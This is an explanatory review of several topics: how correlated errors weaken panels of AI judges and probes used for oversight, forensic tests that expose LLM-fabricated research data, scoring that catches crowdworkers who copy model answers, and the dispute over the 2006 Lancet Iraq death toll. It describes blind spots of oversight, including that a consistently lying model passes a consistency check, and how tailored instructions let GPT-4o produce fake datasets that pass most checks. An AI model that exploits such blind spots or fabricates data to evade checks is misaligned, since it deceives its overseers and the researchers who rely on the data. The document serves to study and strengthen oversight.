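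The number of shared errors is lowest if every claim in the middle group is true, and highest if every one is false. The answers are consistent with either extreme, so these bounds are sharp. If 90 of the 100 pairs contain at least one claim that both models accept, the number of shared errors could be anything from 6 to 90. To narrow that range, the overseer has to verify some claims or make an assumption about them.

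The minimum also depends on having properly opposed claims. "The suspect was in Lima" and "the suspect was in Bogotá" can't both be true, so a model that accepts both has contradicted itself. But both can be false, so two models that each accept only one may both be wrong. If both claims can be true, accepting both proves nothing. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from datasets with known structure, whereas an overseer would have to write the opposites or have a model write them.

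### What fifteen models had in common

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets: simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers recorded each model's yes-or-no answer, with any reasoning mode switched off, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The probe figures below are for the simpler of two types, which compares the average activity for true and false claims.

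The models accepted claims too readily. On average, a pair of models agreed in accepting 30.2% of false claims. For a fair comparison with the probes, the researchers adjusted the cut-off for text answers until both methods accepted the same number of claims.

| Share of false claims | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
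| Extra from correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Probes had less shared error than the text answers, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for the text answers).

The consistency floor was available for four of the datasets. After the adjustment for yes-saying, it could prove between 30% and 78% of the text answers' shared errors, depending on the dataset. For probes on questions about a passage, it could prove only 5%. In 73% of the probes' shared errors on these questions, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and no one can distinguish it from agreement on the truth without knowing the correct answers.

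Shared flips were common partly because the researchers trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which pushed the probes towards consistent answers. When they trained probes on only one claim from each pair, the provable share on that dataset rose from 5% to 20%. Similarly, models in the forecasting experiments removed their contradictions without becoming more accurate. A model that lied consistently would also pass this check.

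Human reviewers can still concentrate on the agreements most likely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by how close the less confident probe had been to rejecting them. In the most doubtful tenth, 23.2% of the claims were false, compared with 10.2% of all the accepted claims. The ranking needs no labels for the claims under review, but training the probes requires some claims with known answers.

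All the models judged ready-made claims. Their errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing, but this experiment did not test that.

### Why a majority of models may be wrong

Overseers often try to solve the problem by adding more judges. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently.

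Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

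Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 count as about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. Telling the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

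All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 pairs of sentences, and that answer was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, that would have happened about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented. Some of the errors are debatable, because a third of the pairs were chosen from those that human labellers disagreed on most. But the number of effective votes was just as low, about 2.0, on a test where judges chose the better of two responses and the correct choices were fixed in advance.

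The pattern holds well beyond nine judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

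Models also tend to share errors when they estimate numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The average errors of two models on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65, after adjustments to keep extreme questions from dominating the result. Averaging many such models' estimates removes the errors that differ between them but keeps those they share.

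We should expect some overlap even between models with nothing else in common, because hard questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that allowing for question difficulty greatly reduces the measured excess correlation, or even reverses it. But when Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the majority's shortfall on the main dataset.

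The difference lies partly in the definition of difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* infers difficulty from the models' own results, so a misconception that every model holds makes a question "difficult". That may be the right way to study whether models are unusually alike, but when both judges accept a false claim, an overseer has the same problem whatever the reason.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that models can agree even when there is no right answer. They showed models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models matched more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35 on a measure that discounts matches arising only because both models favour the same letter. Shared knowledge of facts can't explain this agreement. The researchers attribute it to similar built-in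 tendencies, which would also affect the models' responses to real questions when they don't know the answer.

The same researchers tested voting on four sets of yes-or-no questions, collecting 25 answers to each question from each of five open models. No voting method was consistently better than taking a single answer. On questions about passages, a majority vote raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but left a larger model at 80%. On 100 forecasts about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as a coin toss. Raising the randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0 hardly helped, changing a model's most common answer only 2.9% of the time.

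They also tried a rule designed for cases where the majority is wrong. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but the average prediction is that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no". It works because the people who know the capital also know that most others don't.

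The language models did not reliably include such an informed minority. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, choosing the opposite of the rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time. On the other question sets, the opposite choice did about as well as chance. An overseer would need the correct answers to know whether to follow the rule or reverse it.

### When a different judge helps

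The simplest way to try to avoid shared errors is to choose judges from different companies. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, the average correlation between probe errors was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs of models ranged from about 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

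Choosing the least correlated pair of judges can let more false claims through. On the simple facts, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of false claims, while the best pair accepted 0.6%. The least correlated models were also less accurate, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of independence. Kohli also found that the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike.

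Similarity also biases the grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one study, nine AI judges graded written answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

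These results also favor using diverse models, since a less similar judge should be less biased. Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more on tasks where the two had differed more, apparently because the weaker model's answers contained knowledge that the stronger one lacked. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy between the models.

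Two judges can catch many of each other's errors even when their errors are correlated. According to figures from Gorbett and colleagues, when the better of two probes accepted a false claim, the other rejected it about 40% of the time. An overseer who investigated every disagreement would find those errors, but would also have to investigate cases where the better probe was right.

Panels also have a practical advantage. Kohli cites 2024 work by Verga and colleagues in which panels of small, diverse models did better than single large judges on six datasets. In Kohli's own tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but identifying that judge requires known correct answers. An overseer without them may reasonably prefer a panel to a judge picked at random.

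Some models do fail in unusual ways. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared 12 models on commonsense questions with misleading cues, and the five least similar pairs all included Claude Opus 4.7. But the comparison counts how often two models both fail, so a model that rarely fails will also look different from the rest.

A large group of models often includes at least one with the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong, so someone who knew which model to trust on each question could score very well. But when the models had to write their own answers to the same science questions, there were some that no model got right. At least part of the apparent diversity on multiple-choice tests must therefore come from lucky guesses or from hints in the options.

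More independent judges would help, if overseers could get them. By Kohli's formula, halving the correlation between judges to about 0.20 would raise nine judges from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest training models on separate data or with different objectives, or giving them search and other tools that bring in outside evidence. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers would provide between four and six independent votes on the same kinds of questions, about twice as many as the nine models.

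## Fabricated datasets exposed by their own arithmetic

Inventing a dataset is harder than inventing a single answer, because hundreds of made-up numbers have to be consistent with each other. Scientific fraud investigators rely on this. They often have only the published paper, but they can still check whether real patients could have produced its numbers. Language models can now invent a table of patients in minutes, and researchers have begun to run the same kinds of tests on these tables.

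### Averages that whole numbers can't produce

Suppose a paper says that 20 people rated their pain in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and that the average was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so something in the paper is wrong. In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) named this check after the "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

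For an average M of N whole numbers, reported to two decimal places, the total must satisfy:

N × (M − 0.005) ≤ total < N × (M + 0.005)

In the example, the total would have to lie between 69.3 and 69.5. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so an average made up at random would fail the test 80% of the time. With 50 people the failure rate drops to 50%, and with 100 or more every average passes.

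Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to 71 of them. According to the published version of *The GRIM Test*, 36 of the 71 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several.

Honest data can fail GRIM in several ways, so it would be rash to conclude that half of these articles were fraudulent. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) warns about problems including wrong sample sizes and combined scores. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the average could be 66/19, which rounds to 3.47. If each person's score was itself the average of three ratings, the average could be 208/60, which also rounds to 3.47. In a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic found averages that seemed impossible, and the researchers replied that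 each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible.

In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, two groups of 40 people had average self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77. The nearest averages that 40 whole-number scores can give are 227/40 = 5.675 and 231/40 = 5.775, which round to 5.68 and 5.78. Cutting off the last digit instead of rounding would explain both reported figures. That doesn't clear the paper, which the journal later retracted after concerns about its data and p-values.

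GRIM detects fabrication only when someone makes up the average itself. If an AI system invents 20 individual ratings and a program averages them, the result always passes. In *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) make the same point about anyone who invents plausible patients and then calculates correctly. Detecting this kind of fabrication requires testing the patterns in the data.

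### Groups that are too alike or too different

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment, so the groups' average ages and weights before treatment should differ slightly, by about as much as chance would produce. Barnett (2022), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, explains that people who invent trials often make the groups implausibly similar to get past reviewers. Others make them too different, probably because they don't know what random data look like.

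The British anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a test for both. For each measurement, it calculates the probability that random assignment would produce groups at least this similar. Across many genuine trials, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test then converts each probability into a z-score (its position on a bell curve), adds up the z-scores for the trial and divides the sum by the square root of their number.

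Suppose a trial reports ten measurements, and on each one the groups are closer together than in 80% of random assignments. None of these is odd by itself, and each has a z-score of −0.84. Together they give:

10 × (−0.84) / √10 = −2.66

If the measurements were independent, random assignment would produce groups this similar in only about one trial in 250. But measurements can be related. Heavier patients, for example, tend to have higher blood pressure. If each pair of the ten scores has a correlation of 0.4, the divisor rises from √10 to √46, and groups this similar would occur in about one trial in nine.

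Carlisle's best-known case was Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthesiologist who already faced accusations of fabrication. In 2012 Carlisle analysed nearly 170 trials that Fujii had conducted over two decades. Retraction Watch's *Update on Fujii* (2012) reported that 28 of 33 variables had distributions that chance did not explain, with probabilities from 1 in 25 to less than 1 in 10³³. Carlisle's original formula was flawed, and a corrected method reduced the number of suspicious trials from 117 to 102, but the data as a whole remained extremely improbable. Fujii responded in a letter to the journal that had published the analysis, which Retraction Watch's *Potential retraction record holder Fujii to Anaesthesia* (2012) summarised as saying that Fujii was no statistics expert but that the studies had integrity. After an investigation, journals retracted 172 of Fujii's papers.

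The evidence against Fujii came from many trials by one person, and screening single trials by different researchers is much less reliable. Carlisle later applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight journals, with a cutoff of one in 10,000, according to Retraction Watch (2017). By chance alone, the test should have flagged about one trial at most, but it flagged about 1.6% of those that journals had not already retracted.

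Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied a looser cutoff to 568 trials from all fields of medicine. This cutoff should flag 10% of properly randomised trials by chance, 5% at each extreme. It flagged 26.2% of the trials, 7.9% because the groups were too alike and 18.3% because they were too different.

Klang and Olsson had already corrected obvious typing errors, such as an average weight of 758 kg. Confusion between the standard deviation and the standard error could explain another 32 of the 149 alarms. In a group of 25 patients, the standard error is a fifth of the standard deviation. Reporting the standard error as the standard deviation therefore makes the patients look a fifth as varied as they were, so an ordinary difference between groups looks very large.

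Correlated measurements could explain more. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all of a trial's measurements, the share of trials that were too alike fell to 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance. The excess of trials that were too different shrank but remained even at a correlation of 0.8. So the excess of trials that were too alike, which Barnett considers more suggestive of fraud, is also easier to explain innocently. Nobody investigated the flagged trials, so the true false-alarm rate is unknown. In Barnett's simulations, a similar test gave many false alarms on skewed or rounded data and on categories such as sex.

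*Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that such tests can show that published data are unreliable, but that only an investigation can show why. The same caution applies to accusations of fabrication based on daily death totals.

### The fake eye-surgery trial

Investigators can test far more if they have the individual records. Mo and colleagues report that editors at the journal *Anaesthesia* audited patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them.

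In a 2023 paper in *JAMA Ophthalmology*, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare described using GPT-4 to invent patient records for a trial of two cornea transplants, one that replaces the full thickness of the cornea and one that replaces only the front layers. The fake data showed better results for the partial transplant. A real trial with 77 participants had found the two operations about equally good for up to two years, according to the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*.

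The journal *Nature* asked two researchers, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the dataset. They found inconsistencies, but only after a thorough search, and Wilkinson called such data "at least superficially plausible". A blogger who got the dataset from the Italian team was less impressed. The resulting post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, lists seven flaws:

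- There were no missing values.
- The entries for patients with two treated eyes made no sense.
- Some patients' names did not match their recorded sex.
- Too many patients were 17 years old.
- The surgery dates were unevenly spread, and some fell on weekends.
- Visual acuity took only five different values.
- The second and third digits of two measurements were not random enough.

Most of these mistakes involve details that nobody would think to specify when requesting fake data. A program can give each column the right average without relating it to the others, so a patient's name may not match their sex. If it picks dates at random, about two in seven fall on a weekend. If it draws ages from a bell curve and raises any below the minimum to the minimum, too many patients will be exactly that age. Real records don't have these mistakes because they describe real people and hospitals with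 opening hours.

However, a complete lack of missing values, which is also on the list, is not good evidence of fabrication. Researchers often remove incomplete records before they analyse or share data, so the post is wrong to call this impossible in real life.

### Whether newer models still fail

The Italian team then tried to make fake data that would pass the tests. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. These failed 103 of 304 checks (33.9%), and all 12 had mismatched names, weekend visits and implausibly weak correlations between variables. The researchers then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such mistakes. Its 12 datasets failed only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%), and four passed as authentic.

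If every check had been a statistical test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, genuine data would have failed about 15 checks. The comparison is rough, because some checks, such as matching names to sexes, should hardly ever fail on real records. Still, a person who knows the tests can get a model to produce data that passes most of them.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked for invented results in research papers about language technology. They had GPT-4o write 976 fake papers and compared their tables with those in 1,012 genuine ones. The fake tables looked normal, but their numbers were too tidy, with more repeated values, sorted columns and smooth trends. The researchers trained a classifier on these and other signs, including how hard the numbers were for a language model to predict compared with the headings. In a separate test set, it caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers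 and falsely flagged 5.4% of the genuine ones.

At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier caught only 21.8% of papers written by GPT-5.2. This doesn't necessarily mean the newer model invents better numbers, since the classifier was trained only on GPT-4o's. One simpler version caught 3.0% of the GPT-5.2 papers while flagging 5.5% of the genuine ones, worse than choosing papers at random.

Suppose GPT-5.2 had written 100 of 10,000 submitted papers. Even at the better rate, the classifier would catch about 22 of them and wrongly flag about 535 of the others, so 96% of its flags would be false. Huang and colleagues recommend it only for choosing which papers to review by hand.

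The newest models have the same trouble with relationships between columns, at least when nobody specifies them. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, gave three models the averages, spreads and ranges for data on 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures, but no correlations. Each model then produced 1,000 fictional patients. The aim was to make useful practice data, not to deceive anyone.

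| | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hospital stay (days) | 31.8 | 39.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| Correlation between length of stay and amount of rehabilitation | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Correlation between wait for surgery and wait for rehabilitation | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.422 |

In Claude's figures, patients who stayed longer received hardly any more rehabilitation, which would make a reader suspicious even without the real data. In 24 of the records, the patient received more rehabilitation than could fit into the stay, even at a generous daily limit. None of the real records or Gemini's records had this problem.

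Gemini's data would fail a different test. The averages of a fresh sample of 1,000 patients from the same population would typically differ from the original ones by about 0.036 standard deviations, but Gemini's differed by 0.001. If someone passed the data off as a new sample, the two groups would be far too alike, which is the problem Carlisle's method is designed to detect. Each model produced only one dataset, so these results are weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

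Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, found another case of numbers that fit together too well. They had a language model write a program to generate readings from an electrical circuit. By Ohm's law, resistance equals voltage divided by current. In the invented data, this held to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is no more than a computer's rounding error. In the real experiment, the typical discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms, because instruments measure voltage and current separately and each measurement has its own noise. A forger who knew this could easily add noise.

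### Workers who copy a model's answers

Human labellers can check AI judges only if they do the work themselves. Some submit a language model's answers instead, and when the task is to tick a box, there is no writing style to reveal this. For matters of opinion, such as whether a comment is offensive, there may also be no correct answer to compare their answers with.

Simply rewarding agreement between workers would favour the cheats, because two people who copy the same model agree with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead reward agreement that the model can't explain. The overseer asks a language model the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, a worker's score is:

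score = agreement with a colleague on the same question − agreement across two different questions

Suppose the model calls 100 comments toxic, and honest workers call 60 of them toxic. Two honest workers might agree on the same comment 80% of the time. One worker's answer to one comment would match the other's answer to a different comment 52% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An honest worker's score is the difference between these rates, 0.28. A worker who copies the model calls all 100 comments toxic and agrees with an honest colleague 60% of the time in both comparisons, for a score of 0.

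In practice, the overseer's copy of a model's answers is less exact, because the model may answer differently when asked again. To guarantee that no one can gain by any form of cheating, the overseer's copy must account for nearly everything that the cheating workers' answers have in common with one another and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, and found that this condition generally did not hold. Even separate answers from the same model had more in common than the overseer's copy could explain. A worker who did the task properly might therefore still gain by mixing in a model's answers.

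A weaker assumption is enough to catch workers who just copy or guess on some or all questions. It is that, after the overseer accounts for the model's answers, two humans' answers still have more in common than a human's and a cheat's, or two cheats'. This generally held when the overseer used the same model as the cheats, but not reliably when it used a different one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on existing labels from human workers, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. The table gives the average chance that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

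| Task | New score | Best of four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Is the comment hateful? | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Is the comment offensive? | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Is the comment toxic? | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Which of two AI answers is better? | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The new score's advantage was small on the first three tasks and large on the last. In the worst tenth of trials on the last task, the new score fell to 0.77 or lower, while every alternative fell to 0.45 or lower and so tended to rank cheats above real workers. Older methods often did better when none of the cheats used a language model.

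The false-alarm rate depends on where an overseer sets the cutoff, so these figures don't measure it. Some real workers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had harder questions or had cheated in the original study. The overseer also had the advantage of using GPT-4 to catch people who copied GPT-4. With real workers, an overseer would have to guess which model they were using.

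## Iraq 2006: a survey tested by what its total implied

Readers of a survey, like readers of a clinical trial, usually see the totals but not the individual records. In October 2006 the British medical journal *The Lancet* published a survey estimating that violence had killed about 601,000 Iraqis since the American-led invasion of March 2003. Critics couldn't go back to the surveyed households, so they worked out what else would have to be true if the total were right.

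### How 300 deaths became 601,000

*Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006) describes a cluster survey, in which interviewers visit groups of neighbouring households to reduce travel and risk. The researchers allocated 50 clusters among the provinces, mostly by population. For each cluster, a team of Iraqi doctors chose a main street at random, then a residential street that crossed it, then a house. From that house they moved from neighbour to neighbour until they had interviewed 40 households. Three clusters ended up in the wrong provinces, and dropping them left 1,849 households with 12,801 members.

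The families reported 629 deaths since January 2002. The doctors asked for a death certificate in 545 cases and saw one in 501, which is 92% of those cases and 80% of all the deaths. Of the deaths, 300 were violent and happened after the invasion. The surveyed provinces had about 26.1 million people, so each violent death in the sample represented about 2,000 in the country. The 95% interval for the national total of violent deaths ran from 426,000 to 794,000. The certificates are good evidence that the deaths happened, but they can't show that the 47 places surveyed were typical of Iraq.

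### Two lower totals

The Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries ran with the World Health Organization, interviewed 9,345 households. *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (Alkhuzai, Ahmad and colleagues, 2008) used the survey to estimate 151,000 violent deaths by June 2006, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. Iraq Body Count, a British-based project that collects media reports of killings, had recorded 47,668 for the same period. That count covers only civilians, while both surveys include combatants.

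| Violent deaths per day | March 2003 – April 2004 | May 2004 – May 2005 | June 2005 – June 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* survey | 231 | 491 | 925 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | 128 | 115 | 126 |
| Iraq Body Count (civilians) | 43 | 32 | 55 |

The two lower totals are not fully independent. The family survey's interviewers could not safely visit 115 of their 1,086 clusters, mostly in Anbar and Baghdad, so Alkhuzai and colleagues used Iraq Body Count's figures to estimate the deaths there. This raised the violent death rate by 36%. They then assumed that families had failed to report 35% of deaths, which raised the rate by about another half. Without these two adjustments, the estimate would have been around 72,000. In *The Violent Death Toll from the Iraq War* (2024), the economist Michael Spagat, a long-standing critic of the *Lancet* survey, calls the argument for the second adjustment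 weak.

Burnham and his co-authors expected their total to be far above any count of reported deaths. They cite Guatemala, where newspapers reported over half of political killings in quiet years but under 5% in the most violent ones. A companion report, *The Human Cost of the War in Iraq* (Burnham, Doocy and colleagues, 2006), also argues that the survey and Iraq Body Count show almost identical trends. These two defences conflict. In the table, the survey's daily toll quadruples while Iraq Body Count's rises by about a quarter. If the survey is right, the share of deaths that the media recorded fell from 19% to 6%. That fits the Guatemalan example, but it means the trends don't match. The graph in the *Lancet* paper seems to compare the survey's death rates with running totals, which can only go up.

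### A thousand killings a day

Dardagan, Sloboda and Dougherty (2006) of Iraq Body Count responded within days with *Reality checks*. They derived five consequences from the *Lancet* total and called them extreme and improbable. They were defending their own much lower count, but anyone can repeat their arithmetic.

The check began with the 91 violent deaths in the survey's sample for the first half of 2006. Multiplying these by 2,000 gives about 180,000 deaths, or 1,000 a day. United Nations reports, which combined figures from the Baghdad morgue and the Ministry of Health, gave 80 a day. If the survey's estimate was right, official records missed about 920 killings a day.

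Neither the officials nor the media recorded every death, and killings of one or two people are the easiest to miss. According to an appendix to the companion report, three assassinations a day in each of 75 towns would add up to more than 270,000 deaths in 40 months. Most Western reporters were in Baghdad and would have seen few of them. In *Statistics and the Scale of Societies*, Healy (2006) makes a similar point about readers who found the survey's total incredible. Large societies have far more deaths than anyone notices. The United States, for example, has nearly two and a half million a year.

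But scattered shootings can't explain the car-bomb deaths. The sample had 30 of these between June 2005 and June 2006, which implies 60,000 nationally, or about 150 a day. Car bombs in Iraq Body Count's database killed seven or eight people on average, so 150 deaths a day would require about 20 deadly bombings. The Pentagon recorded two or three bombings a day, including those that hurt nobody. Half of the car bombs in the database exploded outside Baghdad, so the media were not simply ignoring the rest of the country.

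This looks like the strongest of the five arguments, but it depends on very few deaths. Spagat reports that a single cluster had 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the published tables end. The paper's yearly figures add up to 300 only if the 91 deaths for 2006 include those 24. Without them, the toll for the first half of 2006 falls from 1,000 a day to about 740. The published tables don't show how the 24 people died. If one car bomb killed them all, and the 30 car-bomb deaths include them, the other six deaths imply only about four deadly bombings a day, which is much closer to the Pentagon's figure.

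### Eight hundred thousand wounded

Wars usually injure more people than they kill, and the injured have good reason to go to hospital. Iraq Body Count assumed three wounded for every death from an explosion or air strike, and one for every two gunshot deaths. From May 2004 to June 2006, the sample had 111 deaths of the first kind and 133 from gunshots:

(111 × 3 + 133 × 0.5) × 2,000 ≈ 800,000 wounded

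Over roughly the same two years, the Ministry of Health recorded 59,372 wounded people treated in hospital. Its monitoring centre collected figures from hospitals by telephone every day, but not from the Kurdish-administered regions.

The three-to-one ratio came partly from the ministry's own records, which showed 2.9 wounded per death. If hospitals missed more of the dead than of the wounded, that ratio is too high. Iraq Body Count's *A Dossier of Civilian Casualties 2003–2005* counted only about 1.7 wounded per death. Using 1.7 for explosions and air strikes lowers the estimate to about 510,000, still more than eight times the hospital figure.

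The summary of *Reality checks* goes too far when it concludes that over 90% of the wounded never received hospital treatment. The ministry's figure counts only the wounded whom hospitals reported. According to the companion report, 12,000 of Iraq's 34,000 doctors had emigrated, 2,000 had been murdered, and unregulated private clinics were providing much of the care. Lost records and private treatment could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it they would have to account for several hundred thousand injured people.

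### Half a million death certificates

If 92% of the 601,000 violent deaths had certificates, Iraqi officials must have issued about 550,000. Iraq Body Count compared this with the roughly 50,000 violent deaths known to the Ministry of Health and the Baghdad morgue. The official figure was certainly incomplete. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Difficulties Counting Iraq's War Dead* reports that the health minister put the toll at 100,000 to 150,000 in November 2006, and that many families buried their dead without going through a hospital or undertaker. But this explains little of the gap, because most families in the *Lancet* survey did have certificates.

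Burnham and colleagues instead argue that local officials issued the certificates but the government failed to count them. They write that even before the war the government counted only a third of deaths, recording fewer than 40,000 in 2002, when 120,000 would have been normal. Iraq Body Count obtained the official figure for 2002, which was 84,025 without the Kurdish regions. Those regions had about 12% of the population, so the government had counted about 80% of the deaths expected in the rest of the country, if the projected total of 120,000 is right.

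The ministry's figures for deaths from all causes allow a fairer comparison than the 50,000 violent deaths. The survey implies about 210,000 violent deaths in 2005. Adding non-violent deaths at the pre-war rate gives roughly 340,000 deaths outside the Kurdish regions, of which the ministry registered 115,785, or about a third. If the survey's total is right, registration fell from about 80% of deaths to about a third in three years. That is a large fall, but wartime chaos makes it less implausible than nine in ten death certificates disappearing.

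If registration had instead stayed at 80%, the increase since 2002 would mean about 40,000 additional deaths a year. The Iraq Family Health Survey implies about 44,000 violent deaths a year. The agreement is only rough, since the population was also growing, but it favours the lower total.

### One man in fifteen

The sample included 235 men aged 15 to 59 who died violently, which implies 470,000 such deaths nationally. Iraq Body Count calculated that this was one in 15 men of that age, and at least one in ten in the most violent provinces. The group found it hard to believe that no agency had noticed so many deaths.

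This argument restates the survey's own result in a more shocking form, without comparing it to any outside record of deaths. A census could have shown whether so many men were missing, but Iraq had not held a complete one since 1987, as Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues (2013) note in *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*.

The remaining consequence was an increase in killings by the American-led coalition. Families in the sample attributed 16 deaths to the coalition in the period that included the invasion and 43 in the last period, which implies about 32,000 and 86,000 nationally. Media reports showed no sign of such an increase. But Burnham and colleagues acknowledge that the families may have been wrong about who was responsible.

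The five results aren't independent evidence against the survey, because all of them multiply deaths from the same sample by 2,000, and the violence that kept reporters away could also have disrupted hospitals and ministries. Price and Ball (2014), in *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, use Iraq as one of two cases in which biased records of killings could mislead policymakers. Even so, for the survey to be right, every outside source would have had to miss most of what it was supposed to record. Iraq Body Count concluded that the survey had probably sampled too many violent places, but admitted that it didn't know how.

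### A bias towards main streets

Johnson, Spagat and colleagues (2008) proposed an explanation in *Bias in Epidemiological Studies of Conflict Mortality*. The doctors chose residential streets that crossed main streets, and these residential streets may have been unusually dangerous because patrols, markets and parked cars attract attacks. People who lived further from the main streets had no chance of being sampled.

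The same five researchers set out the calculation in *Sampling bias in systems with structural heterogeneity and limited internal diffusion* (2008). They assumed that ten people lived out of the survey's reach for every one within it, and that the reachable streets were five times as dangerous. They also assumed that people spent 13/14 of their time in their own zone, because most women, children and old people stayed near home. Taking the risk in the safer zone as 1:

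- **Residents within reach:** 13/14 × 5 + 1/14 × 1 = 4.71
- **Residents out of reach:** 13/14 × 1 + 1/14 × 5 = 1.29
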